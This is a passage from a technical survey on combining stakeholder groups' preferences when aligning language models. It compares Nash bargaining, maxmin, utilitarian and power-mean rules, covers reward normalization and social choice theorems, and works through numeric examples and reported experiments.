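$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(k^2 + \frac{p\,k^2 \log p}{n} + \log\frac{n}{\delta}\right)}$$

Zhong and colleagues use different letters. The bound falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many. The coefficient $C^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the kinds of responses the best policy gives, so it is large if annotators rarely saw such responses. Inside the brackets, $k^2$ comes from learning each group's mix of patterns, and the middle term comes from learning the patterns themselves, which the groups share.

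Sharing helps most when there are many groups. Learning each reward function separately would replace the middle term with roughly $p$. Ignoring constants, the middle term is smaller than that only if $n$ exceeds $k^2 \log p$. With 4,096 features and five patterns, that takes more than about 200 groups, so the theorem doesn't show a benefit for a developer with only a handful. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than $C^*\sqrt{k/m}$. The bound's dependence on the amount of data therefore can't be improved, though its dependence on $k$ might be.

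Zhong and colleagues obtain the same bound for the utilitarian sum and the lowest reward, so the bound gives no statistical reason to prefer one rule. Mandal and Gan appear to reach the opposite conclusion, showing that when a learner discovers how its environment works through trial and error, its losses under the Nash objective can grow exponentially with the number of groups. Much of the difference comes from the units. Mandal and Gan measure losses in the product itself, which can be enormous when each group's reward adds up over many steps. Zhong and colleagues take the $n$th root first, and in their main setting each response is a single step.

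The guarantee also assumes that annotators answer honestly, although groups can sometimes gain by misreporting. It covers only policies that always give the same response to a prompt. If a prompt had only two responses, worth (10, 1) and (1, 10) to two groups, the method could not choose the coin flip between them that the Nash rule recommends.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine responses per prompt. The method came closer to the best product than learning each party's rewards separately, and its error fell as the data grew. Pooling all the comparisons into one reward model left a large gap from the best product, which more data did not close. The Nash policy also achieved a higher sum of rewards and a higher lowest reward than the pooled policy. This is useful evidence for keeping the groups' data separate, but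 the simulation did not include a language model or compare the Nash policy with one trained to maximize the sum of the same separately learned rewards.

### Bargaining over gradient updates

Nash-MTL, which Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for training one model on several tasks, applies the product to individual training steps. If $g_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$, a small change $\Delta$ to the model's parameters improves that objective by about $g_i^\top \Delta$. At each step, the method looks for the change that solves

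$$\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i \log\big(g_i^\top \Delta\big)$$

When stakeholders bargain over each update, the fallback is the current model, so the fallback changes with every update. The final result therefore depends on where training starts and which path it takes. For instance, a model that already gives response A is Pareto optimal, so no small update can help newcomers without hurting specialists, and bargaining over updates leaves the model unchanged. Bargaining over outcomes, with the reference model as the fallback, would still move the model from A to B.

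*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) includes Nash-MTL among nine methods for training language models on several objectives. Lu and Jiang trained small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems accurately, clearly and concisely. When they used Nash-MTL on two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak as training continued. Most of the other methods had the same problem. On Qwen3-1.7B, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives under the same procedure.

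Such a fall could not happen if training took tiny steps that each improved every objective. Real training estimates gradients from samples and takes larger steps, so even if each update is meant to improve every objective, some may be worse by the end. The objectives in this experiment were also qualities of an answer rather than the preferences of different groups, so the results are little evidence of whether people would find the compromises fair.

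### Nash learning is not Nash bargaining

Nash learning from human feedback, the game between two policies described earlier, is named after the Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to Nash bargaining.

Zhong and colleagues propose both a pessimistic Nash welfare algorithm and a method for preferences that no reward function can represent, such as cyclic ones. The second method averages the groups' preference margins for each pair of responses and looks for a lottery that no other strategy beats on average. It is an equilibrium method, so the axioms and guarantees of Nash bargaining do not apply to it.

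## Whether different stakeholders' rewards can be put on one scale

Adding the specialists' rewards to the newcomers', or checking which is lower, assumes that a point of reward means the same to both groups. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility, and many distrust it because people have no shared scale to check it against. A developer who shares their doubts might use only each group's own preferences, without comparing groups. Two results from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, show how little this approach can do.

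### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Suppose that each group ranks at least three responses, and a developer wants a rule that turns the groups' rankings into one overall ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings, and the overall ranking is always complete and free of cycles.
2. If every group prefers one response to another, the overall ranking does too.
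3. The overall order of two responses depends only on how each group ranks those two. (This is Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash's axiom of the same name is about removing options, not about changing preferences.)
4. No single group always gets its way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives an example of what the third condition rules out. Three voters rank four candidates, with four points for first place, three for second, and so on. Two voters rank them B, A, C, D and the third ranks them A, B, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the third voter moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

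Rewards show how strongly each group prefers one option to another, which rankings don't. In the running example, the newcomers gain twice as much from having B instead of A as from having C instead of B. But Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds with this extra information if each group's rewards have their own arbitrary unit and zero.

The newcomers' rewards for A and B are 1 and 3. If their scale is arbitrary, we can subtract 1 and multiply by 50 to get rewards of 0 and 100 that express the same preferences, and other rescalings can produce any two numbers in the same order. Comparing the gap between A and B with the reward for C could show its relative size, but the third condition prevents the rule from using C. The rule can therefore use only the order of A and B, which is the same information Arrow started with.

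According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, some rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions if we can compare people's levels of welfare, their gains and losses, or their positions relative to a zero point. The alternative is to abandon the third condition and let each group's scale depend on how it rates the other responses, as normalization methods do. The political scientist Gerry Mackie has criticized the condition for excluding relevant information. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would make the ranking of Gore and Bush independent of what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot.

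### What each rule has to compare

The three rules need different information:

| Rule | Changes that never affect the choice | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Adding a constant to one group's rewards | A common unit |
| Maxmin | Adding the same constant to every group's rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number | Common levels |
| Nash | Multiplying one group's gains over its fallback by a positive number | A zero point for each group |

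The utilitarian sum requires a common unit because it weighs one group's gains against another's losses. The worst-case rule, maxmin, requires reward levels that can be compared across groups because it depends on which group has the least. The Nash rule requires no comparison between groups, but it does require a baseline for measuring each group's gains. The power means between the sum and the Nash product require a common unit and a common zero.

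When the options are fixed outcomes, maxmin requires only an order of reward levels across groups. People sometimes recommend it for this reason, since an order seems easier to establish than a unit. But a policy is a lottery over responses, and for lotteries maxmin needs a common unit as well as common levels, which makes it the most demanding of the three rules. Suppose three responses are worth (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5) to two groups. A coin flip between the first two gives each group an expected 5.5, so maxmin prefers it to the third. Replacing every reward by its square root keeps all the levels in the same order, but the coin flip is now worth about 2.08 to each group and the third response about 2.24, so maxmin prefers the third response.

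If levels and units are both comparable, the Nash product loses some of its appeal. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, in this setting, the only rules that satisfy a short list of conditions are leximin and rules that agree with the utilitarian sum except when totals tie. The conditions include the Pareto principle, Arrow's independence, equal treatment of people and a minimal concern for equity. The product fails because adding the same constant to everyone's welfare can change which option has the highest product, even though that shift means nothing in this setting.

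### What preference comparisons reveal

Suppose that response $y$ is worth $u_i(x,y)$ to group $i$ on the scale we would like to know, and that $\eta_i$ measures how consistently the group's members choose. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

$$P_i(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\eta_i\,[u_i(x,y) - u_i(x,y')]\big)$$

With unlimited data, the reward model learns

$$r_i(x,y) = \eta_i\,u_i(x,y) + c_i(x)$$

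The comparisons determine the product $\eta_i u_i$ up to an additive constant, but not the choice consistency $\eta_i$ and the utility $u_i$ separately. When two responses differ by one point of learned reward, 73% of choices go to the better one, so the utility difference that a point represents depends on how noisy the group's choices are. A group that chooses less consistently therefore gets smaller reward differences for the same differences in utility.

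Annotators' comparisons don't determine the constant $c_i(x)$ at all. It can even differ from one prompt to the next, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A trained reward model still outputs a definite number for each response, but the zero point of its scale is arbitrary. If an engineer takes the minimum of two reward models' raw outputs, the result therefore depends on both models' arbitrary zero points.

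Inconsistent choices can have many causes, few of which relate to how much people care. If a tenth of a group's clicks are random, agreement on a true gap of 3 points falls from 95% to 91%, and the reward model learns a gap of about 2.3. A true gap of 6 points becomes about 2.9. Careless annotation therefore shrinks large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, so no single multiplier can correct it.

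Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, develop Edgeworth's 1881 suggestion of using the smallest difference a person can notice as a common unit. They show that consumer choices alone are then enough to compare gains between people. This is the best defence of adding Bradley-Terry rewards as they are, but it oddly gives more influence to people who can detect finer distinctions. For example, specialists may easily tell two technical explanations apart even if the difference matters little to them, while newcomers may be unable to tell which would help them more. The method also doesn't put people's utility levels on a common scale, so it is of little use for maxmin.

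Zhong and colleagues set the missing zero point of the rewards by assumption. They add the same constant $C_0$ to every party's rewards to keep them positive. This constant cancels from every comparison, so the assumption cannot be checked against the data.

In the running example, adding $C_0$ to both groups' rewards gives A a Nash product of $(10 + C_0)(1 + C_0)$ and B a product of $(7 + C_0)(3 + C_0)$. If the policy has to pick a single response, the Nash rule picks B when $C_0$ is below 11 and A when it is above 11. A developer who allows for a wider range of possible rewards has to use a larger constant, which moves the Nash rule closer to the sum. The maxmin choice does not depend on the size of the constant, as long as all parties share it.

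### Rescaling the running example

Different changes to the newcomers' rewards affect the three rules in different ways. The number in brackets is the newcomers' expected reward on their original scale.

| Change to the newcomers' rewards | Utilitarian | Nash | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A (1) | B (3) | C (4) |
| Multiply by 4 | C (4) | B (3) | 5/11 A, 6/11 B (2.1) |
| Add 5, with the fallback still at zero | A (1) | 5/6 A, 1/6 B (1.3) | 1/5 A, 4/5 B (2.6) |

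Multiplying by 4 gives A, B and C rewards of (10, 4), (7, 12) and (4, 16). C now has the highest sum, 20, so under the sum the newcomers get their favorite response. Under maxmin they do worse than before, because the best lottery gives both groups about 8.4 points on the new scale, which is only 2.1 of the newcomers' original points. Larger rewards increase the newcomers' influence on the sum, but under maxmin they make the newcomers look better off and so reduce their priority. With negative rewards the effect on maxmin is the opposite, because multiplying −1 by 4 makes a group look worse off. A developer who doesn't know the right unit therefore can't tell which group an error would favor without first choosing a rule, and groups may have a reason to exaggerate their rewards under one rule and understate them under another.

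Adding 5 to the newcomers' rewards leaves the utilitarian choice at A, but it makes the newcomers look better off under maxmin, which again leaves them worse off in practice. It has a similar effect on the Nash rule, but only because the table keeps the fallback at zero. If the developer scores the reference model with the same reward model, the newcomers' fallback also rises by 5 and the change cancels out, as Nash's invariance axiom requires.

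The Nash rule therefore suits Bradley-Terry data well, as long as the fallback is the reference model. But it would also stay at B if the newcomers really cared four times as much. Anyone who thinks a group with more at stake should have more influence will see this as a defect.

### Normalizing by range or spread

Normalization gives each group a scale based on its own rewards. *MPO*, the less compute-intensive alternative to MaxMin-RLHF, explains why maxmin needs a step like this. If one group's reward model scores every response lower than the other models do, the policy will depend largely on that group, however well it is already doing. According to *MPO*, earlier work commonly addresses this by subtracting each group's lowest reward or by measuring rewards in standard deviations from the average.

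Applying the main methods to the running example gives these policies:

| Each group's rewards before combining | Utilitarian | Nash | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | A | B | C |
| Minus the group's lowest reward | A | B | B 75%, C 25% |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | B | B | A 14%, B 86% |
| In standard deviations from the average | B | A 8%, B 92% | A 9%, B 91% |
| Quantile among all lotteries | B | B | A 7%, B 93% |
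| Minus the group's highest reward | A | – | A 40%, B 60% |

The three methods that change the unit as well as the zero bring all three rules to B or close to it. In this example the choice of normalization matters more than the choice of rule, even though researchers often treat normalization as a technical detail. (The Nash rule has no entry in the last row because no policy would give either group a positive gain.)

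Subtracting each group's lowest reward from its other rewards assumes that every group's worst response is equally bad for it. The subtraction doesn't change the unit of each reward, so the utilitarian sum still ranks responses the same way. The lowest reward is also hard to determine for a language model, since the worst possible response is probably gibberish that no annotator has judged.

Rescaling to run from 0 to 1 also assumes that every group's best response is equally good for it. Adding up the rescaled rewards is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that it is the only rule for preferences over lotteries that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The main change is to the independence condition, which now lets the overall ranking depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another. They argue that comparing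 people by their preferences alone requires giving up the original condition, because evidence that one person's preference is stronger must come from how they rank other alternatives.

*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* derives the same rule from Harsanyi's axioms by looking at how a planner trades off the groups' chances. Under relative utilitarianism, moving one percentage point of probability from a group's worst response to its best counts equally for every group. In the running example, that shift is worth 0.06 points to the specialists and 0.03 to the newcomers, and the rule treats these gains as equal.

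Rescaling every group's rewards to the same range is an attractive way to give each group an equal say, but it is less suitable for measuring how much is at stake. A group that hardly cares which answer it gets will have the same range as one that cares a great deal. A completely indifferent group has no range to rescale, so the developer leaves it out, but the slightest preference, or a little noise in its reward model, would give it full weight. The *Social Choice Theory* entry notes a related problem with treating one person's best and worst options as equivalent to another's, because some people have expensive tastes and others have learned to want little because little was available to them.

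Range normalization can also make the result depend on responses that no sensible policy would use. Suppose we add a response worth (−20, 1) to the running example. It is much worse than A for the specialists and no better for the newcomers. But it stretches the specialists' range from 6 points to 30, so each of their points counts for a fifth as much. The response with the highest normalized sum changes from B to C, which is worth three points less to the specialists.

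The results also depend on the choice of endpoints. If 0 stands for the reference model's reward instead of the reward of the worst of the three responses, maxmin gives Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, which uses A about 6% of the time instead of 14%.

Dividing each reward by its standard deviation is less sensitive to a single extreme response than rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defended this method in 2020 as the best way to give equal influence to each person, or to each moral theory, being compared. The result depends on how common each type of response is. Suppose one group cares about a feature that appears in 1% of responses, another cares about one that appears in half, and each feature is worth one point to the group that wants it. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so the rare feature counts as a gain of about 10 and the common one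 as a gain of 2. Rescaling from 0 to 1 would treat the two gains as equal. A developer therefore has to decide which responses to use when measuring the standard deviation, and the reference model's own responses are an obvious choice.

Developers face a version of this problem even with only one group. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a medical model on several reward signals, including rules that output 0 or 1 and reward models with continuous scores. Without normalization, signals with larger numbers can dominate training, so Xu and colleagues put all the signals on one scale using fixed reference statistics. If a developer instead recalculated the statistics as the policy improved, the scale would change during training, and a signal would gain weight simply because most answers had come to score nearly the same on it. These signals measure qualities such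 as correctness and formatting, so a developer can test whether a scale produces better medical answers, but no such test can settle how to compare the preferences of two groups.

The *Social Choice Theory* entry suggests comparing people by resources or capabilities instead of preferences. For language models, a developer could compare how often each group's questions get a correct answer, or how often users finish the task they came with. Such measures have a common unit and a natural zero, and they are closer to what Rawls had in mind than any reward model is. They provide little information about tone or politics, where the groups often disagree about something other than whether the model is useful.

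### Ranks instead of rewards

A policy's quantile is the fraction of alternatives that a group likes less than that policy. It depends only on how the group ranks the options, so rescaling the group's rewards doesn't change it.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use ranks in a method that directs training toward the trade-offs a model handles worst. A reward with larger numbers would dominate the search for those trade-offs, so they replace each reward in a batch of eight responses with a smoothed rank:

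$$\tilde r_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \ne j} \sigma\big(\tau\,(r_j - r_k)\big)$$

When $\tau$ is very large, the formula gives the fraction of the other seven responses that score lower, which doesn't depend on the rewards' scale. Lee and colleagues use $\tau = 1$, so the result still depends somewhat on scale. With this value, if the rewards come from a Bradley-Terry model, the formula gives the response's Borda score within the batch. The objectives in their experiments were qualities such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, and rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 instead made little difference to the results. The policy still trains on a weighted sum of the raw rewards.

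In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) rate a policy for each stakeholder by its quantile, the share of all possible policies that the stakeholder likes less. In the running example, the possible policies are the lotteries over A, B and C. These form a triangle with one response at each corner, and shares are measured by area. Always choosing B has a quantile of 50% for the specialists and 67% for the newcomers. The max-quantile rule maximizes the lower of the two groups' quantiles. It chooses A about 7% of the time and B otherwise, and each group prefers this lottery to 57% of all lotteries.

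Alamdari and colleagues prove that the policy at the center of the set of policies reaches a quantile of at least $1/e$, or about 37%, for every group, however many groups there are. With a single prompt and three responses, this policy picks a response at random, and the guarantee rises to 44%. The proof uses the fact that any flat cut through the center of a convex shape leaves at least $1/e$ of its volume on each side. Each group's preferences define such a cut, with the policies the group likes less than the central policy on one side.

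The guarantee means little for language models, because nearly all possible responses are gibberish. Almost any fluent policy would beat nearly every randomly chosen one in every group's opinion, so all the quantiles would be close to 100%. Comparing the policy with a sample of the reference model's responses would avoid this, but the result would then depend on the sample.

### The warehouse experiment

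Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with five warehouses, each of which can be normal, at risk or having an incident. An inspector can visit at most one warehouse at a time, and a visit returns it to normal. Each stakeholder cares about certain warehouses and loses reward when an incident happens there. The researchers also multiplied each stakeholder's penalties by a random factor. The largest possible factor was 20 times the smallest with five stakeholders and 40 times with ten.

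They then applied several rules and rescaled each stakeholder's return so that 0 is the worst possible for that stakeholder and 1 is the best. The table gives the Gini index of these rescaled returns, where 0 means perfect equality, and their geometric mean, which they call Nash welfare. Both figures are averaged over ten simulated environments.

| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 5 stakeholders | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 10 stakeholders |
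|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The egalitarian rule here is leximin. Under 90% approval, a stakeholder approves of a policy if it likes that policy at least as much as 90% of all policies, and the rule selects the policy with the most approvals. The Borda rule adds up the stakeholders' quantiles.

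With five stakeholders, each caring about a different warehouse, the utilitarian policy almost ignored one stakeholder, which explains its very low Nash welfare. The egalitarian rule also produced unequal results, because all the rewards in this simulation are zero or negative. A stakeholder with a large penalty factor therefore looks badly off and gets priority even when it is doing well by its own standards. Max-quantile gave the most equal results in both settings, although the Borda rule had higher Nash welfare with ten stakeholders.

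The scoring favors the rules that ignore scale because it removes the random factors, which were included in the rewards used by the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. If the factors were meaningless, the test is fair and shows how badly an arbitrary scale can distort both rules. But if an incident really does harm one stakeholder 20 times as much as another, the utilitarian policy was right to protect that stakeholder first, and the normalized scores penalize it for this.

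Alamdari and colleagues did not try the utilitarian and egalitarian rules on rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from quantiles and how much from removing the random factors. They used Nash welfare only as a measure in this experiment, so we don't know how a policy trained to maximize it would have done.

### Turning maxmin into minimax regret

*MPO* normalizes each group's reward by subtracting the reward that group could get under its own best policy. Maxmin then minimizes the largest regret, where regret is the same as the alignment gap in Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

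The derivation starts from the formula for group $i$'s best policy under the KL penalty:

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r_i(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_i(x)}, \qquad Z_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r_i(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The number $Z_i(x)$, known as the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r_i(x,y) - \beta \log Z_i(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

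The left-hand side is the normalized reward. Averaging it over the responses of a shared policy $\pi$ and subtracting the KL penalty gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

This is zero when $\pi = \pi_i$ and negative otherwise, so the average of $\beta \log Z_i(x)$ must be the most that group $i$ can get after the penalty. With $F_i(\pi)$ for the group's expected reward minus the penalty, its regret is

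$$F_i(\pi_i) - F_i(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) obtain a related formula for individual steps of a model's reasoning. They also write the best achievable value as a logarithm of this kind and use a KL divergence to account for behavior that departs from the best policy.

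The maxmin rule with normalized rewards is therefore

$$\min_\pi \max_i \; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

It looks for a policy as close as possible to the favorite of whichever group is furthest away. To find it, give each group a weight $\lambda_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and define the geometric mixture

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)} \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\lambda_i}$$

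where $Z_\lambda(x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda) - \mathbb{E}_x \log Z_\lambda(x)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$. By the minimax argument for the ordinary maxmin rule, the solution uses the weights least favorable to the developer, which here minimize $\mathbb{E}_x \log Z_\lambda(x)$. All groups with a positive weight then have the same regret.

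Suppose there are two possible responses, and group 1's best policy gives the first one 90% of the time while group 2's gives it 20% of the time. The least favorable weights are about 0.48 for group 1 and 0.52 for group 2, and the geometric mixture with these weights gives the first response 58% of the time. This mixture differs from choosing one of the groups' policies at random for each answer. If a response has a probability of 40% under one group's policy and 0.1% under the other's, choosing between the policies with equal probability would give it about 20% of the time. In an equally weighted geometric mixture, its probability is proportional to $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.001} = 0.02$, which usually makes it much less likely than 20%. Each group can therefore nearly veto responses that its own policy would almost never give.

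The formula also saves computation, because a developer who has already trained one policy per group only has to find the weights for combining them, with no further reinforcement learning. However, the developer has to keep all the policies in memory and find new weights whenever a group is added.

The normalization in *MPO* only partly achieves the shared scale that the paper describes. Subtracting $\beta \log Z_i(x)$ cancels the unknown constant $c_i(x)$ for every prompt, which solves the problem of the missing zero, but it leaves the unit unchanged. In the running example, minimizing the largest regret gives the newcomers 2.2 points. If we multiply their rewards by 4, the policy chooses B six times out of seven and C otherwise, and they get about 3.1 points on their original scale. Larger numbers help a group here, as they do under the sum, because they make its losses look bigger.

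A group can also have the largest regret even when it is better off than every other group. Someone who supports maxmin because of Rawls's concern for the least advantaged may not want to give that group priority.

In its main experiment, *MPO* applies the method to Qwen2.5-7B with three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows each trained model's lowest win rate across the three objectives.

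| Method | Lowest win rate, $\beta = 0.1$ | Lowest win rate, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| *MPO* | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |

Reward Soups averages the parameters of the single-objective models with equal weights. *MPO* did best at both settings, but with the weaker penalty it lost to the original model on helpfulness more often than it won. In that run, the weight on humor was close to zero because the model trained for harmlessness already had a high humor reward.

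The MaxMin-RLHF baseline measured rewards in standard deviations and used reinforcement learning, while *MPO* minimized regret by mixing policies that were already trained. The difference in their results could come from the normalization, the training method or both, so the experiment is better evidence for mixing policies, which takes less compute, than for regret as the right way to compare groups.

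## Which fairness and consistency properties each rule has

Once the groups' rewards are on one scale, choosing a rule means deciding how much a point of reward should count when it goes to a group that is already better off than the others. The exponent $\alpha$ in the power mean introduced earlier expresses that decision. It is 1 for the utilitarian sum, 0 for the Nash product and minus infinity for maxmin.

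### What the exponent measures

A small gain for group $i$ raises the power mean in proportion to $V_i^{\alpha-1}$. If the specialists have twice the newcomers' reward, a small gain for the newcomers therefore counts $2^{1-\alpha}$ times as much as an equal gain for the specialists. The two gains count equally under the sum, but the newcomers' gain counts twice as much under the Nash product, four times as much when $\alpha = -1$, and about 2,000 times as much when $\alpha = -10$. Economists call $1-\alpha$ the degree of inequality aversion.

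The power mean is itself a reward level. It is the equal reward for every group that would be exactly as good as the actual profile:

| Exponent | A (10, 1) | B (7, 3) | C (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | **5.5** | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | **4.79** | 4 |
| 0 (Nash) | 3.16 | **4.58** | 4 |
| −1 | 1.82 | **4.2** | 4 |
| −∞ (maxmin) | 1 | 3 | **4** |

Response A gives the groups 5.5 points on average, but at exponent 0 it ranks only as high as giving each group 3.16 points. A developer who picks that exponent would give up an average of more than two points per group to remove the inequality. Exponents above 1 favor inequality, so an exponent of 2 would rank (10, 1) above (7, 7).

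A few requirements lead to this family. Suppose a ranking of positive reward profiles is continuous, improves whenever some group gains and none loses, treats groups equally, and doesn't depend on groups that a choice leaves unaffected. With three or more groups, it must then rank profiles by a sum $\sum_i g(V_i)$ for some increasing function $g$. If multiplying everyone's rewards by the same number must leave the ranking unchanged, $g$ has to be a power or a logarithm. If the ranking must also never favor inequality, the exponent is at most 1. *Projection Optimization* uses axioms of this kind to justify the family. Maxmin is a limit of rules that meet all these requirements, but it violates two of them, because its ranking may not improve when one group gains and can depend on a group that the choice doesn't affect.

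The intermediate exponents also have a practical use. According to Zhong and colleagues, Bakker and colleagues used welfare functions from this family in 2022 to fine-tune language models toward consensus among people who disagreed.

### Training for any exponent

With an exponent below 1, a developer can't simply add the reward models together and run the standard pipeline. *Projection Optimization* replaces the problem with a series of weighted sums. The developer first trains one policy per reward model and sets a target, such as a power mean of at least 0.5. The method then repeats four steps:

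1. Combine the trained policies into the best policy for the current weights, using a geometric mixture.
2. Estimate that policy's reward profile from samples.
3. Find the nearest profile that meets the target.
4. Shift the weights toward the rewards that fall short.

Changing the exponent requires another search for weights but no new training. In experiments with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, seven rounds were enough.

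The target has to be realistic, because an overambitious one changes the rule without the developer noticing. In the running example, a target of 4 points for each group leads to C, the maxmin choice. A target of 10 points for each leads to B, because (7, 3) is closer to (10, 10) than any other available profile.

With an exponent of 0.5, the method came closer to its target than all three baselines in nine of ten settings. Two of those baselines optimize a different quantity, a weighted sum. The third combined the rewards directly but had to replace negative rewards with zero, because a power mean needs non-negative numbers, and it performed badly. The method and MaxMin-RLHF each did better in one of two tests. With harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives, the method's lowest reward was 0.03 and MaxMin-RLHF's was −0.14. With harmlessness and humor, the lowest rewards were 1.10 and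 1.15, and neither method reached the target of 1.5 for each objective.

### Comparing the rules

The table below treats each rule as a ranking of reward profiles. It assumes that every reward is a positive gain over the reference model and that groups have equal weights and report honestly.

| Property | Maxmin | Leximin | Utilitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto: a policy ranks higher if every group gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
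| Strong Pareto: a policy ranks higher if some group gains and none loses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal treatment: swapping two groups' rewards changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transfers: moving reward from a better-off to a worse-off group is an improvement | Sometimes a tie | Yes | Always a tie | Yes |
| Priority: the worse-off of two groups prevails, whatever the other loses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
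| Unaffected groups make no difference | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity: tiny changes in reward never cause a jump in the ranking | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New options never lower the lowest reward | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New options never make any group worse off | No | No | No | No |
| Each group gets at least $1/n$ of its best possible gain | No | No | No | Yes |

Maxmin fails strong Pareto because it ties (4, 4) with (9, 4), as shown earlier. The Nash rule satisfies strong Pareto only because the table covers only positive gains, so no product is zero.

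Equal treatment here means equality between groups, not people, so splitting a group in two can change the result.

Halpern and colleagues illustrate transfers with a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but the Nash rule favors the first because $2 \times 2$ is more than $3 \times 1$. In general, moving $t$ points from a group with $a$ to a group with $b$ changes their product from $ab$ to

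$$(a-t)(b+t) = ab + t(a-b-t)$$

which is larger as long as $t$ is smaller than the gap between them. Maxmin ignores transfers among groups above the minimum, so it ranks (1, 5, 9) and (1, 7, 7) equally.

The priority property is Sen's equity axiom for two people, which economists usually call Hammond equity. In the move from B to C, the specialists lose three points and the newcomers gain one. Under Hammond equity, C is at least as good as B, but the move lowers both the sum and the product.

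Maxmin fails the next test, which requires the ranking of two options not to depend on the reward of a group that gets the same from both. It ranks (3, 5, 1) and (4, 4, 1) equally because the lowest reward in both is 1. If the third group had 9 instead, maxmin would rank the second profile higher. Under maxmin, then, a group whose low reward no option can raise can stop the other groups' rewards from affecting the ranking. Leximin passes because the third group's reward appears in both sorted lists and cancels, and the Nash rule passes because that reward multiplies both products by the same number.

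Leximin's lack of continuity matters because learned rewards always contain errors. Leximin ranks rewards of (4, 100) for groups 1 and 2 above (4, 5), but it would rank (4.001, 5) above (4, 100). An error of 0.001 points in group 1's reward can therefore lower group 2's reward by 95 points. Maxmin would treat (4, 5) and (4, 100) as a tie, which a developer could break sensibly.

Adding new options can't lower the highest achievable minimum, because the old policy is still available. But individual groups can still lose under maxmin. If the only response is worth (4, 9) and a new one worth (5, 5) appears, maxmin switches to the new one and group 2 loses four points. Unlike maxmin, the sum can leave the worst-off group with less than before. If C were the only response and A became available, the sum would switch to A and the newcomers would drop from 4 points to 1.

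### A guaranteed share

A natural minimum for each group is $1/n$ of the most it could gain, because drawing one of the $n$ groups at random and using its favorite policy would give each group at least that much on average. This assumes that no group's favorite policy gives another group a negative gain. In the running example, the minimum is half of each group's best possible gain, which is 5 points for the specialists and 2 for the newcomers. The sum chooses A, which gives the newcomers only 25% of their best possible gain. Maxmin chooses C, which gives the specialists only 40% of theirs. Nash bargaining chooses B, which gives the specialists 70% and the newcomers 75%. The earlier bound on the Nash policy guarantees that it always meets the minimum.

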